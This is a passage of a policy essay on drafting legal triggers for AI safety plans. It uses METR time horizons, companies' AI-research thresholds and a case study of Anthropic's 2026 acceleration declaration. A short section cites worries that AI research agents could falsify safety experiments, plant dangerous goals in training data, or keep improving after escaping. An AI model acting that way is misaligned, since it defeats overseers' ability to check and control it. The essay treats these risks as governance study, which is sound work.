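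The score can also change after publication. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166, three points below its November score. Whatever the reason, three points is about two and a half months of progress, so the trigger has to specify which edition of the index and which model settings count.

The choice of benchmark also affects which models a threshold catches. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A threshold of 165 on the software version would have caught Fable 5.1 and missed Astra, even though Astra had the higher overall score. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and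 none met the group's standard for an employee.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such scales because no measure of AI has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer, but one more point or one more doubling may mean a large gain in AI ability at one level and a small gain at another. If Lewis is right, a steady trend on either scale is weak evidence of how quickly danger is approaching. A threshold could still work, because it only has to mark a recognisable level of ability, but the warning time calculated from it would be much less certain.

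### Ways to move the number

Developers normally want a long horizon because it is good advertising. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of METR's task set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, mostly hacking competitions and machine-learning exercises. A developer could buy similar tasks from a data supplier and train on them, and one or two extra successes would lengthen the horizon noticeably. The essay doesn't claim that anyone does this deliberately, but companies train models on such work because customers pay for it, which could make the horizon grow faster than general ability.

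A developer facing a duty to plan would want its models to have a short time horizon, meaning that they can do only short tasks alone. It could leave out training that lengthens the horizon, but it would then have a worse product to sell. It could avoid the trigger more cheaply by keeping a strong model internal, because METR publishes horizons only for models that are already public. The trigger should therefore cover internal models too, including those a developer never intends to release.

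Whoever chooses the tasks can also greatly change the result. In early 2026, horizons estimated from another benchmark, WeirdML, were almost four times as long as METR's. Messy tasks would shorten the horizon, while long tasks that split into easy pieces would lengthen it. METR excludes long tasks that split this way, and counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks rather than as one long task. The independent body should choose the tasks and keep them secret. It will have to replace them as models improve, and when it does, it should run the same models on the old and new sets and adjust the threshold by the difference.

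Token budgets are easier to manipulate without anyone noticing. A model that runs out of tokens halfway through a long task fails it, however capable it is, so METR checks whether each model had enough tokens. The agent software may also affect the result, and METR has run separate tests with Claude Code and Codex, the model developers' own coding agents.

A trigger could give each attempt a budget equal to the cost of hiring a person to do the task. For a 334-hour task at $100 an hour, that is about $33,000. Six attempts at each of 30 such tasks could then cost up to $6 million. A leading developer can afford that but a nonprofit may not be able to, so the law should make the developer pay without letting it choose when a run stops.

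## Writing a trigger based on automated AI research

Task length matters to a drafter mainly because AI that can finish long research projects could take over AI research. A trigger can also be based directly on the automation of AI research. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI, and recursive self-improvement as full automation of that work, with no human intervention. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

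### Why many people see a deadline here

AI that is good at research can help build its own successors, which may be even better at research. The AI Security Institute warns that the resulting speed-up could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. OpenAI has said that safety research should inform whether the whole field slows down as it gets closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

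*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for such a trigger. The paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at American and Chinese institutions. It calls the arrival of strong autonomous research ability a "natural deadline" for preparing safety, security and governance measures.

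They argue that dangerous capabilities could improve inside a company before its government notices them, and that a stolen or escaped model could keep improving after it left. They also argue that AI agents doing the research could falsify safety experiments or plant dangerous goals in training data, while the staff understood less and less about how their own systems were made.

Only the first part depends on faster progress, which may not come. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that full automation might only keep the current trend going. Clymer and colleagues also accept that AI may never improve itself rapidly and cheaply. But even if progress stayed at today's pace, a company that automated its research would still need a plan, because its staff might no longer be able to check the evidence that its models were safe.

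Clymer and colleagues wrote that most safety practices need over two years of preparation. Preparation that began in 2025 would therefore last until at least 2027, the year Lifland and colleagues expect a company to prefer AI researchers to its best human team. Clymer and colleagues also projected that AI might handle week-long software tasks by early 2027. Going by METR's figure for Astra, AI reached that level in September 2026. However, their paper describes its thresholds as communication tools, "not triggers for action", so a drafter who borrows them has to supply the legal detail.

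### Telling self-improvement from ordinary development

AI companies have always used software to build software, so a trigger must distinguish recursive self-improvement from normal work. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell the two apart and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. The essay is part of the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which is developing guidance with companies and researchers. The institute sees broad agreement that recursively self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what form it should take.

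Current practice is already hard to classify. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee said the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI running experiments under human direction. This is not recursive self-improvement on the AI Security Institute's definition, because people still give directions. But an employee who approves every experiment without reading it is also giving directions, in a sense, and nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. Clymer and colleagues note the same problem with a red line that international scientists proposed in 2024, under which no AI could improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

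A company could therefore avoid a trigger worded as "no human intervention" by keeping one person involved. Such a trigger would also fire too late for planning, so a planning trigger should fire at an earlier stage of delegation. The companies' own thresholds are a useful place to look for that stage.

### What the companies' thresholds require

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical threshold can each be met in either of two ways.

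| | Anthropic | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a superhuman research scientist |
| Pace | Twice the baseline | – | Five times the baseline |
| Baseline | The expected pace and the fastest extended pace without significant AI help, whichever is higher | The same researchers in 2024 | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
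| Duration | None; an expected doubling counts | – | "Sustainably for several months" |
| Cause | Automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling | The model | The model |

Google DeepMind also has thresholds for AI research. Clymer and colleagues quote its description of the risk, in which people misuse models that can speed up AI progress, leading to the unsafe attainment or spread of other powerful models. A drafter starting from that description would have to add the case in which an AI acts against its developer without being misused.

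These thresholds mix different kinds of test. A substitution test measures whether AI could replace the staff, and an output test measures whether progress is faster. Companies also report a third kind of measure, the share of the work that AI does, but do not use it as a threshold.

### Substitution: could AI replace the staff?

Anthropic's substitution test is about what a model could do, so a company cannot avoid triggering it by keeping its researchers employed. The test is also met earlier because it allows the AI to cost more than the researchers it could replace. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, AI that does the same job for $5 million counts, even though no company would switch to save money yet.

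This kind of test can in principle fire before any acceleration, because a developer can test a new model before putting it to work. But it may fire very late, because a model that lacks a single required skill will fail it. IFP divides AI research into engineering and "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth trying, and finds the evidence of rapid progress less clear for taste. An AI that could do all the engineering but had poor taste could not replace the whole staff, so it would fail the test. Yet a few people with good judgement could direct an enormous amount of AI work, and progress might already be very fast.

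OpenAI's version is harder to apply because the framework does not define "superhuman research scientist" or name a test for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the evaluations behind Critical ratings in biology and hacking, but its section on self-improvement covers only High. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's condition would be met before or after Anthropic's. A superhuman agent that cost a hundred times as much as a human researcher would meet OpenAI's condition but not Anthropic's.

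OpenAI's High level is a weaker form of substitution, in which AI does the work of additional assistants rather than replacing existing staff. A company would reach this level much earlier, and could estimate whether it had by comparing teams that have the model with teams that have an extra human engineer instead. The terms "mid-career" and "highly performant" are open to interpretation, but far less so than "superhuman".

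### Output: is progress faster?

Output tests measure the pace of AI research, which is what makes people worry about a deadline. They detect acceleration even if AI still lacks some research skills, and nobody has to judge how good a researcher the AI is. Their weakness is that measuring the new pace delays the trigger.

Anthropic reduces this delay by counting a doubling that it expects as well as one it has observed. This is sensible for a planning trigger, although two auditors with the same data can easily have different expectations. The company also requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so a developer could not avoid the trigger simply by showing that it had also bought more chips.

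Two other clauses make Anthropic's test harder to meet. The pace has to be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. If a company expected 10 points a year on some index but had once sustained 14, it would need 28 points, not 20. The doubling must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration, so a company could argue that its doubling was a one-off. I would remove this second clause from a planning trigger, because a company that has doubled its pace needs a plan whether or not it doubles again.

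The size of a doubling in the pace of AI progress is easy to underestimate. In Anthropic's example, developers' compute triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, two years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years. AI would therefore have to triple the pace of software research to double the overall pace of progress.

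More generally, if software accounts for a share w of ordinary progress, and the pace of software research is multiplied by S while the growth of compute stays the same, the overall pace is

P = 1 + w(S − 1)

Anthropic's example uses w = 1/2. In the Magma essay, a threefold software speed-up makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast, which implies w = 1/4. At that value, AI would have to speed up software research fivefold to meet Anthropic's threshold.

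Anthropic also warns against confusing its test with a doubling of researchers' productivity, because doubling the input does not necessarily double progress. Code output is an even less direct measure of progress. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person at Anthropic had risen eightfold by 2026, but METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores improved about twice as fast as before, according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026).

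### Share: how much of the work does AI do?

AI's share of the work is the easiest measure to collect, since a company can calculate it from its own records. Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so AI accounted for about 76% of the total workdays (3.1 ÷ 4.1).

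If AI does a share s of the work and takes no time over it, people still have to do the rest, so the greatest possible speed-up is

1 / (1 − s)

That is a speed-up of 2 times at a share of 50%, 5 times at 80% and 100 times at 99%. The real speed-up is usually much smaller, partly because s must be a share of the time the work used to take. Suppose writing code took up 40% of a researcher's time and AI now does 80% of it instantly. This saves 32% of the researcher's time, so they work at most 1/0.68 ≈ 1.5 times as fast. Experiments also still take as long as the chips need to run them.

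A share test therefore fires early, catching dependence on AI before it shows up as faster progress. At OpenAI, AI supplied three quarters of research workdays in August, yet in September the company still rated Astra below High for self-improvement. Firing early is an advantage for a planning trigger, provided the drafter sets the line well below 100%. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the possible speed-up, and no auditor could reliably tell the two apart. IFP cites a simple METR forecast in which AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and says that statements from leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic put full automation by 2028.

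The main drawback is that the share of research work done by AI can rise without much else changing. A company could have agents write a lot of code that nobody needs, or run thousands of pointless experiments. A trigger based on that share could also miss a model that did little of the work but produced the best ideas.

Clymer and colleagues found a way round the counting problem. On their definition, AI automates most research and engineering at a company once losing its AI agents would reduce productivity in software research more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. Let U be researcher uplift, meaning how many times more research work people get done with AI. Suppose research output is proportional to N^a, where N is the number of staff. Without AI, output falls to 1/U of its current level. With half the staff, it falls to 1/2^a. The condition is therefore

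U > 2^a

If half the staff do half the research, a = 1 and the threshold is an uplift of 2. If each extra person adds less than the last, say a = 0.5, the threshold is only about 1.4. Either way, the trigger should fire before overall progress doubles. Managers could answer the question in a survey, or the company could have some teams work for a month without AI. A survey would be quicker but less reliable, since people sometimes misjudge how much a tool helps them.

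### The objection to a fivefold line

OpenAI calls its superhuman researcher a leading indicator, which should change before the event, and the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator, which changes only afterwards. The proposal to halt at a two-month time horizon began as an objection to these indicators, especially the lagging one.

Suppose "several months" means six, and the pace jumps at once from normal to five times normal. By the time the indicator fires, the company has made 6 × 5 = 30 months of ordinary progress. At the old doubling time of seven months, that would take AI from week-long tasks to tasks of nearly five working months. OpenAI's own example gives a similar result. The company describes an advance like the one from o1 to o3 happening in four weeks, which would ordinarily take about 20. Six months at the faster pace would produce six or seven such generations.

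Assuming a sudden jump is also generous. If the pace instead doubled every six months, it would take almost 14 months to reach five times normal. AI would make about 35 months' worth of ordinary progress before the six-month period started.

In defence of OpenAI's wording, the superhuman-researcher route could trigger first. A long measurement period also prevents false alarms, which would be disruptive because OpenAI halts further development on reaching Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. The word "sustainably" might also allow OpenAI to act after one four-week generation if it expected the pace to last. On that reading, OpenAI could act after about five months' worth of ordinary progress rather than 30, so a drafter should say which reading applies.

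Even so, I think the objection shows that this line shouldn't be used as a planning trigger. If reaching the line requires a halt until safeguards are set out in writing, someone should write them well before then.

The framework also leaves unclear what to measure. It gives o1 to o3 as an example of a generation but no rule for recognising the next one. If its example had taken a year, a fifth of that would be more than ten weeks instead of four. Algorithmic efficiency is no easier to use. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the ordinary yearly gain runs from twofold to 50-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the upper end is 5.6 times as fast as the lower, so the uncertainty about the normal pace is larger than the fivefold speed-up that the threshold requires. Auditors would do better to use the same index for both periods they compare, so that errors in its scale affect both.

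One fix is to replace the waiting period with a required lead over the baseline. The trigger could fire when a company gets six months ahead of where the ordinary pace would have taken it. That would take a month and a half at five times the ordinary pace, six months at double the pace, and a year at 1.5 times the pace. The trigger would therefore fire quickly when progress is much faster, and after more evidence has built up when it is only slightly faster.

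### Lines at 1.5, 2 and 5

The earlier example of compounding progress shows how much the choice of threshold matters. There, the pace of progress doubles every six months, and danger is 24 months of ordinary progress away when the pace has first doubled. Extending that curve in both directions gives the dates for other thresholds. The last column instead assumes the pace doubles every year.

| Overall pace | Software speed-up needed if w = 1/2 | If w = 1/4 | Time to danger, six-month doubling | Time to danger, one-year doubling |
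|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 2× | 3× | 10.0 months | 14.1 months |
| 2× | 3× | 5× | 7.5 months | 9.1 months |
| 5× | 9× | 17× | 0.4 months too late | 6.7 months too late |

In both cases, AI reaches the danger point before the pace of progress reaches fivefold, so the trigger would come too late even if somebody recognised that pace on the day AI reached it. A six-month wait would make it later still. Slower compounding makes the problem worse, because AI reaches the danger point while the pace is still far below fivefold. A company that settled at three times its old pace would make the 24 months of progress in eight months and never meet OpenAI's lagging indicator.

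A threshold of 1.5 gives more time, but still less than the 10.4 months the lighter plan needs. After subtracting the earlier figure of 4.9 months for detection and declaration, 5.1 months remain with six-month doubling and 9.2 with one-year doubling. The lead rule also leaves too little time. With six-month doubling, it would fire two and a half months after the pace had doubled, with five months left.

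A low line also causes more false alarms. A new training method or a large purchase of chips could raise the pace by half without any help from AI, so a line at 1.5 depends heavily on the clauses about cause and baseline. It is also close to the limits of measurement: METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, rules out a fivefold speed-up but is too wide to show whether the company is above 1.5 or 2. Of the three lines, current methods can judge only the fivefold one with confidence, and it is the least useful for planning.

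### "Pacing" as an if-then rule

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "pace" automated AI development. IFP examined their case and found empirical evidence that companies are moving rapidly towards fully automating AI development. It found less evidence on how much this would speed up AI progress or how dangerous it would be, but judged the possible risks serious enough to justify preparing now.

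IFP also found the word "pacing" too vague to act on and proposed a definition. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and, after careful analysis, set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from those activities to other work, such as running existing models for customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer, including research on how society can withstand new AI capabilities.

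Under this rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today, since IFP is concerned about jumps like the one in hacking ability with Claude Mythos Preview happening every week or every day. IFP also argues that concrete thresholds could help the two sides compromise, because some of their disagreement is about how large a speed-up is possible.

The proposal's main gap is its thresholds. IFP leaves open whether pacing should apply above a certain speed or to particular kinds of capability, and how long policymakers have to decide. A superintelligence safety plan would help companies prepare for pacing, because a company cannot quickly move half its chips to safety research unless it already knows what that research should be. The trigger for the plan should therefore be lower than the trigger for pacing. For example, if a rule required companies to move resources once progress reached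 double its ordinary pace, a company would need to have started its plan before progress sped up at all.

### Starting the plan before progress speeds up

OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement already comes close to such a trigger. OpenAI says the level is meant to help it prepare for Critical self-improvement, which will require large investments in safety research, operations and security. It says it must have made significant progress on these by the time it reaches High. Yet the only safeguard the framework lists for High self-improvement is a set of security controls. Also requiring a superintelligence safety plan at that level would fit OpenAI's reasoning.

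EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement when it launched the model on 17 November, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell below that level. According to Fortune, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own research questions with less human supervision, by March 2028. If OpenAI hits that target and danger comes no sooner, a duty to plan triggered by that rating would give about 16 months, which is enough for the lighter plan but not for the demanding one, which takes 18.5 months. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, even the lighter plan would be ready in time only if the danger came no earlier than about October.

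Anthropic has no equivalent of High, but its policy says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards. Clymer and colleagues' comparison with losing half the staff would be a good candidate. It is less precise than a count of code, but a company cannot meet it by accident or by generating useless work. It also applies to any developer because it doesn't refer to a particular year or model.

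## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research: the Anthropic case

Anthropic is the only AI developer to have declared that it has met a threshold for faster AI progress. It made the declaration in a document for investors on 10 November 2026, after it and METR had repeatedly looked for an acceleration over nine months. The threshold, the second of two in its policy, was progress at double the baseline pace, with automation plausibly explaining much of the increase. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access, so other developers' triggers will probably be harder to measure.

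### The February staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied heavily on nonpublic evidence, including Anthropic's tests of research ability, its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff who used its models.

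METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a survey of 20 people, one miscounted answer moves the result by five percentage points. Even if none of the 20 thinks a model could replace a researcher, the true share among all staff could still be as high as 14%.

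METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. But METR also noticed that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it. This is a worse problem for a planning trigger than the small sample, because staff could truthfully say that a model can't replace them while the company's rate of progress doubled.

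### Counting code and timing tasks

Anthropic published several other measures in June. The best known is the eightfold rise in code per engineer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Claude's share of the code has the same weakness.

Tom's Hardware reported two of the other figures, all of them unaudited. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is a 17-fold improvement in 11 months, while the company's overall progress was perhaps twice as fast as before. This kind of test can show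 that models are getting better at one part of research, but there is no simple way to convert its score into a pace of progress.

Staff estimates of their own productivity are also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes a fourfold gain to mean, most straightforwardly, that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do everything four times faster, including meetings, reading and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful. But an engineer might report a fourfold gain after finishing a single coding task four times faster.

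### August: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its best tests of research tasks had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

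*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the public report as putting the acceleration shown by Anthropic's leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that things other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

METR also read a private version, which was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the leading indicators.

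"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true of that estimate but quite misleading, because a reader would reasonably have assumed 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that the public report understated the acceleration.

METR said in its 5 November review that it was plausible the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The researchers had access to the same unredacted report and broadly agreed about its numbers. They disagreed about whether the figure of 1.97 meant the models had crossed the threshold, given everything that might be wrong with it.

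### What METR did inside the company

On the same day, METR published a wider assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for its data analysis. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records for their scores.

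The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It involves four steps.

1. Score each model on the index.
2. Date it. For an unreleased model, METR could use the day on which most Anthropic employees got access.
3. Estimate how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025.
4. Divide the later rate by the earlier one.

For example, if scores rose by 10 points a year in the first period and 19 in the second, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR's result was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This implies that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

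Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. That argument fits the data poorly once the unreleased internal models are included. A trigger based only on public releases could therefore have missed the acceleration, or at least let the company plausibly deny it.

The measured acceleration also depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline. Progress at Anthropic was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. In the example above, if the normal pace was 12 points a year, the acceleration is only 1.6. To guard against this, Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace without significant AI help as one of its two baselines. METR's baseline was the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, so its figure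 of 1.9 is not a direct answer to the question in the policy. AP (2026) used a third baseline, reporting the finding as a doubling compared with a year earlier.

METR also reanalysed the same scores under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

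| Estimate of the pace | Basis |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's public risk report, August |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from the private version |
| At least 1.5 | System card for Claude Opus 5.5, late September, as Mowshowitz reports it |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of the index |
| 1.4 | The same index with all developers' models |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement, including evidence that it could not publish |

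The last row is the judgement of most, but not all, of the METR team, and it applies to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that nobody knows how well it carries over to messier work. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it less likely that they were biased towards finding one.

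### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the same weeks and had to describe its risks to investors. In the first version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Anthropic used stronger wording a week later, in the version of 2 November. In a new passage, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on internal estimates and expectations for future models (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company also admitted that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration in time.

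METR's two documents came out on 5 November. The next day, Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the project and had seen only the public report.

Anthropic made the declaration in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November. It had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models. It removed a sentence saying that none of its current models had been designated as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

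In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing all of its research staff. This and the statement in the prospectus can both be true, because the card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's expected progress over several. But someone who read only the card would have concluded that the trigger was unmet, a day before the company declared it met. A legal trigger should specify whether it applies to a model or to a company, and one based on the pace of progress can only sensibly apply to a company.

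Anthropic's research probably didn't change much in the eight days between "may imminently meet" and "met". More likely, the company changed its judgement about evidence it mostly already had. By then, 118 days had passed since the models in the August report, and 88 since the report.

The legal setting may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose early, because investors in the United States can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of its prospectus. A trigger that imposes expensive duties gives a company a reason not to disclose. The case is therefore weak evidence that developers would be as ready to declare that they had crossed a threshold if doing so only brought them more work.

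Counting expected acceleration is still the best feature of Anthropic's rule. A benchmark trend rises only after the research behind the new models is done, and Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence lags in this way. But outsiders cannot check an expectation, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. A drafter could keep the benefit by requiring the company to record its forecast, with dates and numbers, when it makes the determination, so that auditors could compare the forecast with events a few months later.

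### Why doubling progress takes much more than doubled productivity

In October, Anthropic staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR found that progress was about twice as fast. The first figure measures researcher uplift, and the second measures the pace at which the company's models improve. Cotra explains how both could be roughly right.

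Cotra's argument starts from the fact that if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to speed up by more than overall progress does. To double the overall pace, the software speed-up S has to be 3 if software accounts for half of ordinary progress, and 2.5 if it accounts for two thirds. Cotra's range is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

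The second step goes from software progress to labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so making them faster does not speed up software progress by the same factor. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. If U is the uplift to labour, b is how much labour matters relative to experiment compute, and experiment compute stays on its old path, then

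S = U^b, so U = S^(1/b)

Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter about equally, so b is 1/2 and the labour uplift is the square of the software speed-up. A software speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

The middle row of the table is Cotra's estimate. The others show what happens if labour matters less or more than she assumes.

| Weight on labour, b | Uplift if software is 2× as fast | Uplift if software is 3× as fast |
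|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10× | 39× |
| 0.5 | 4× | 9× |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 4.8× |

The results are very sensitive to b, which nobody has measured well at a frontier company. Cotra calls the model very simple, and it describes only the start of an acceleration. As research accelerates, the easy discoveries run out sooner, so she suggests the uplift needed today may be around tenfold.

That is surprisingly close to the staff's own figure of 12. If we run the calculation in reverse, with b = 1/2 and software making up half of ordinary progress, an uplift of 12 makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. I would not treat this as confirmation, because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR regarded the result as very loose evidence. An uplift of 6 would still make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, so the polled figure could be twice the true one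 and still seem to agree with METR.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside the company, which is worth far more than giving each of them nine colleagues. If she is right, a reported productivity gain should alarm a regulator less than an equal gain in overall progress. On her assumptions, a company that reported a twofold uplift would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

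That makes uplift attractive as an early trigger. Even the low end of Cotra's range is at least double the uplift needed to meet Clymer and colleagues' test, which a company meets if losing AI would hurt it more than losing half its research staff. A drafter does not need to know whether the uplift is 4 or 12 to conclude that Anthropic has passed a threshold of 2. The remaining difficulty is finding a better measure than a poll for when uplift is still close to the threshold.

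### Testing research judgement directly

Instead of using polls, an evaluator could test judgement about what to try, the skill that models have seemed to lack. The evaluator could give a model several open-ended AI research problems. The model would design the experiments, a fixed coding agent would run them, and the model would draw the conclusions. Human experts would work on the same problems with the same agent, so that programming skill did not affect the comparison.

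If an AI model needed half as much experimental compute as the best expert to get equally good results, Cotra's model would treat that as doubling the compute available for experiments. With equal weights, software progress would be about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, before counting any time saved on coding. This rough calculation assumes that the test problems resemble the choices a company's researchers make. Real research programmes last months and involve choosing the problem as well as the experiment. METR found that models' designs for new AI evaluations were useless, which is a reason to doubt that success on such a test would carry over so widely.

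Still, a test of this kind has two advantages over the index. It can detect an ability before that ability has had time to produce better models, and an outside evaluator can run it on a new model without seeing the company's internal records. A drafter could use a score on the test as a trigger for closer measurement of the company's pace.

### A threshold of 2 when the estimate is 1.3 to 3

METR would have needed far more data to settle the question using the index alone. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, wider above 1.9 than below it to match METR's interval, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. To be 95% confident that a true ratio of 1.9 is below 2, METR would need an error about one sixth as large. Errors usually shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this would take roughly 40 times as much data, which would require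 more models than any company builds in a year.

More data also would not remove the uncertainty that comes from choosing which models to include and how to treat the difficulty of tasks. Those choices produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, but METR's interval covers only errors in each model's score.

METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 runs from 0.65 to 1.5 times its central estimate. If later estimates have the same proportional uncertainty, their ranges will include 2 whenever the central estimate is between about 1.3 and 3.1, and two honest auditors can then disagree about whether the speedup is above 2.

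Waiting for certainty would use up the warning time. In the earlier example where the pace doubles every six months, it takes 3.7 months to rise from 2 to 3.1, and detection and declaration take another 4.9 months. AI reaches the danger point 7.5 months after the pace first reaches 2, so the regulator would declare the crossing about a month after the danger point. If the pace takes a year to double, the declaration would come more than three months after it.

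The drafter therefore has to decide in advance whether an uncertain estimate should set off the trigger. For a planning trigger, the better rule is to fire when the high end of the range reaches 2. The range around the private August estimate of 1.97 would easily have met this test. The rule would not fire for every company, because one whose pace had not changed would have a high end of about 1.5 if the estimate was accurate. A rule that stops development might reasonably use the central estimate instead.

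### Showing that AI is the cause

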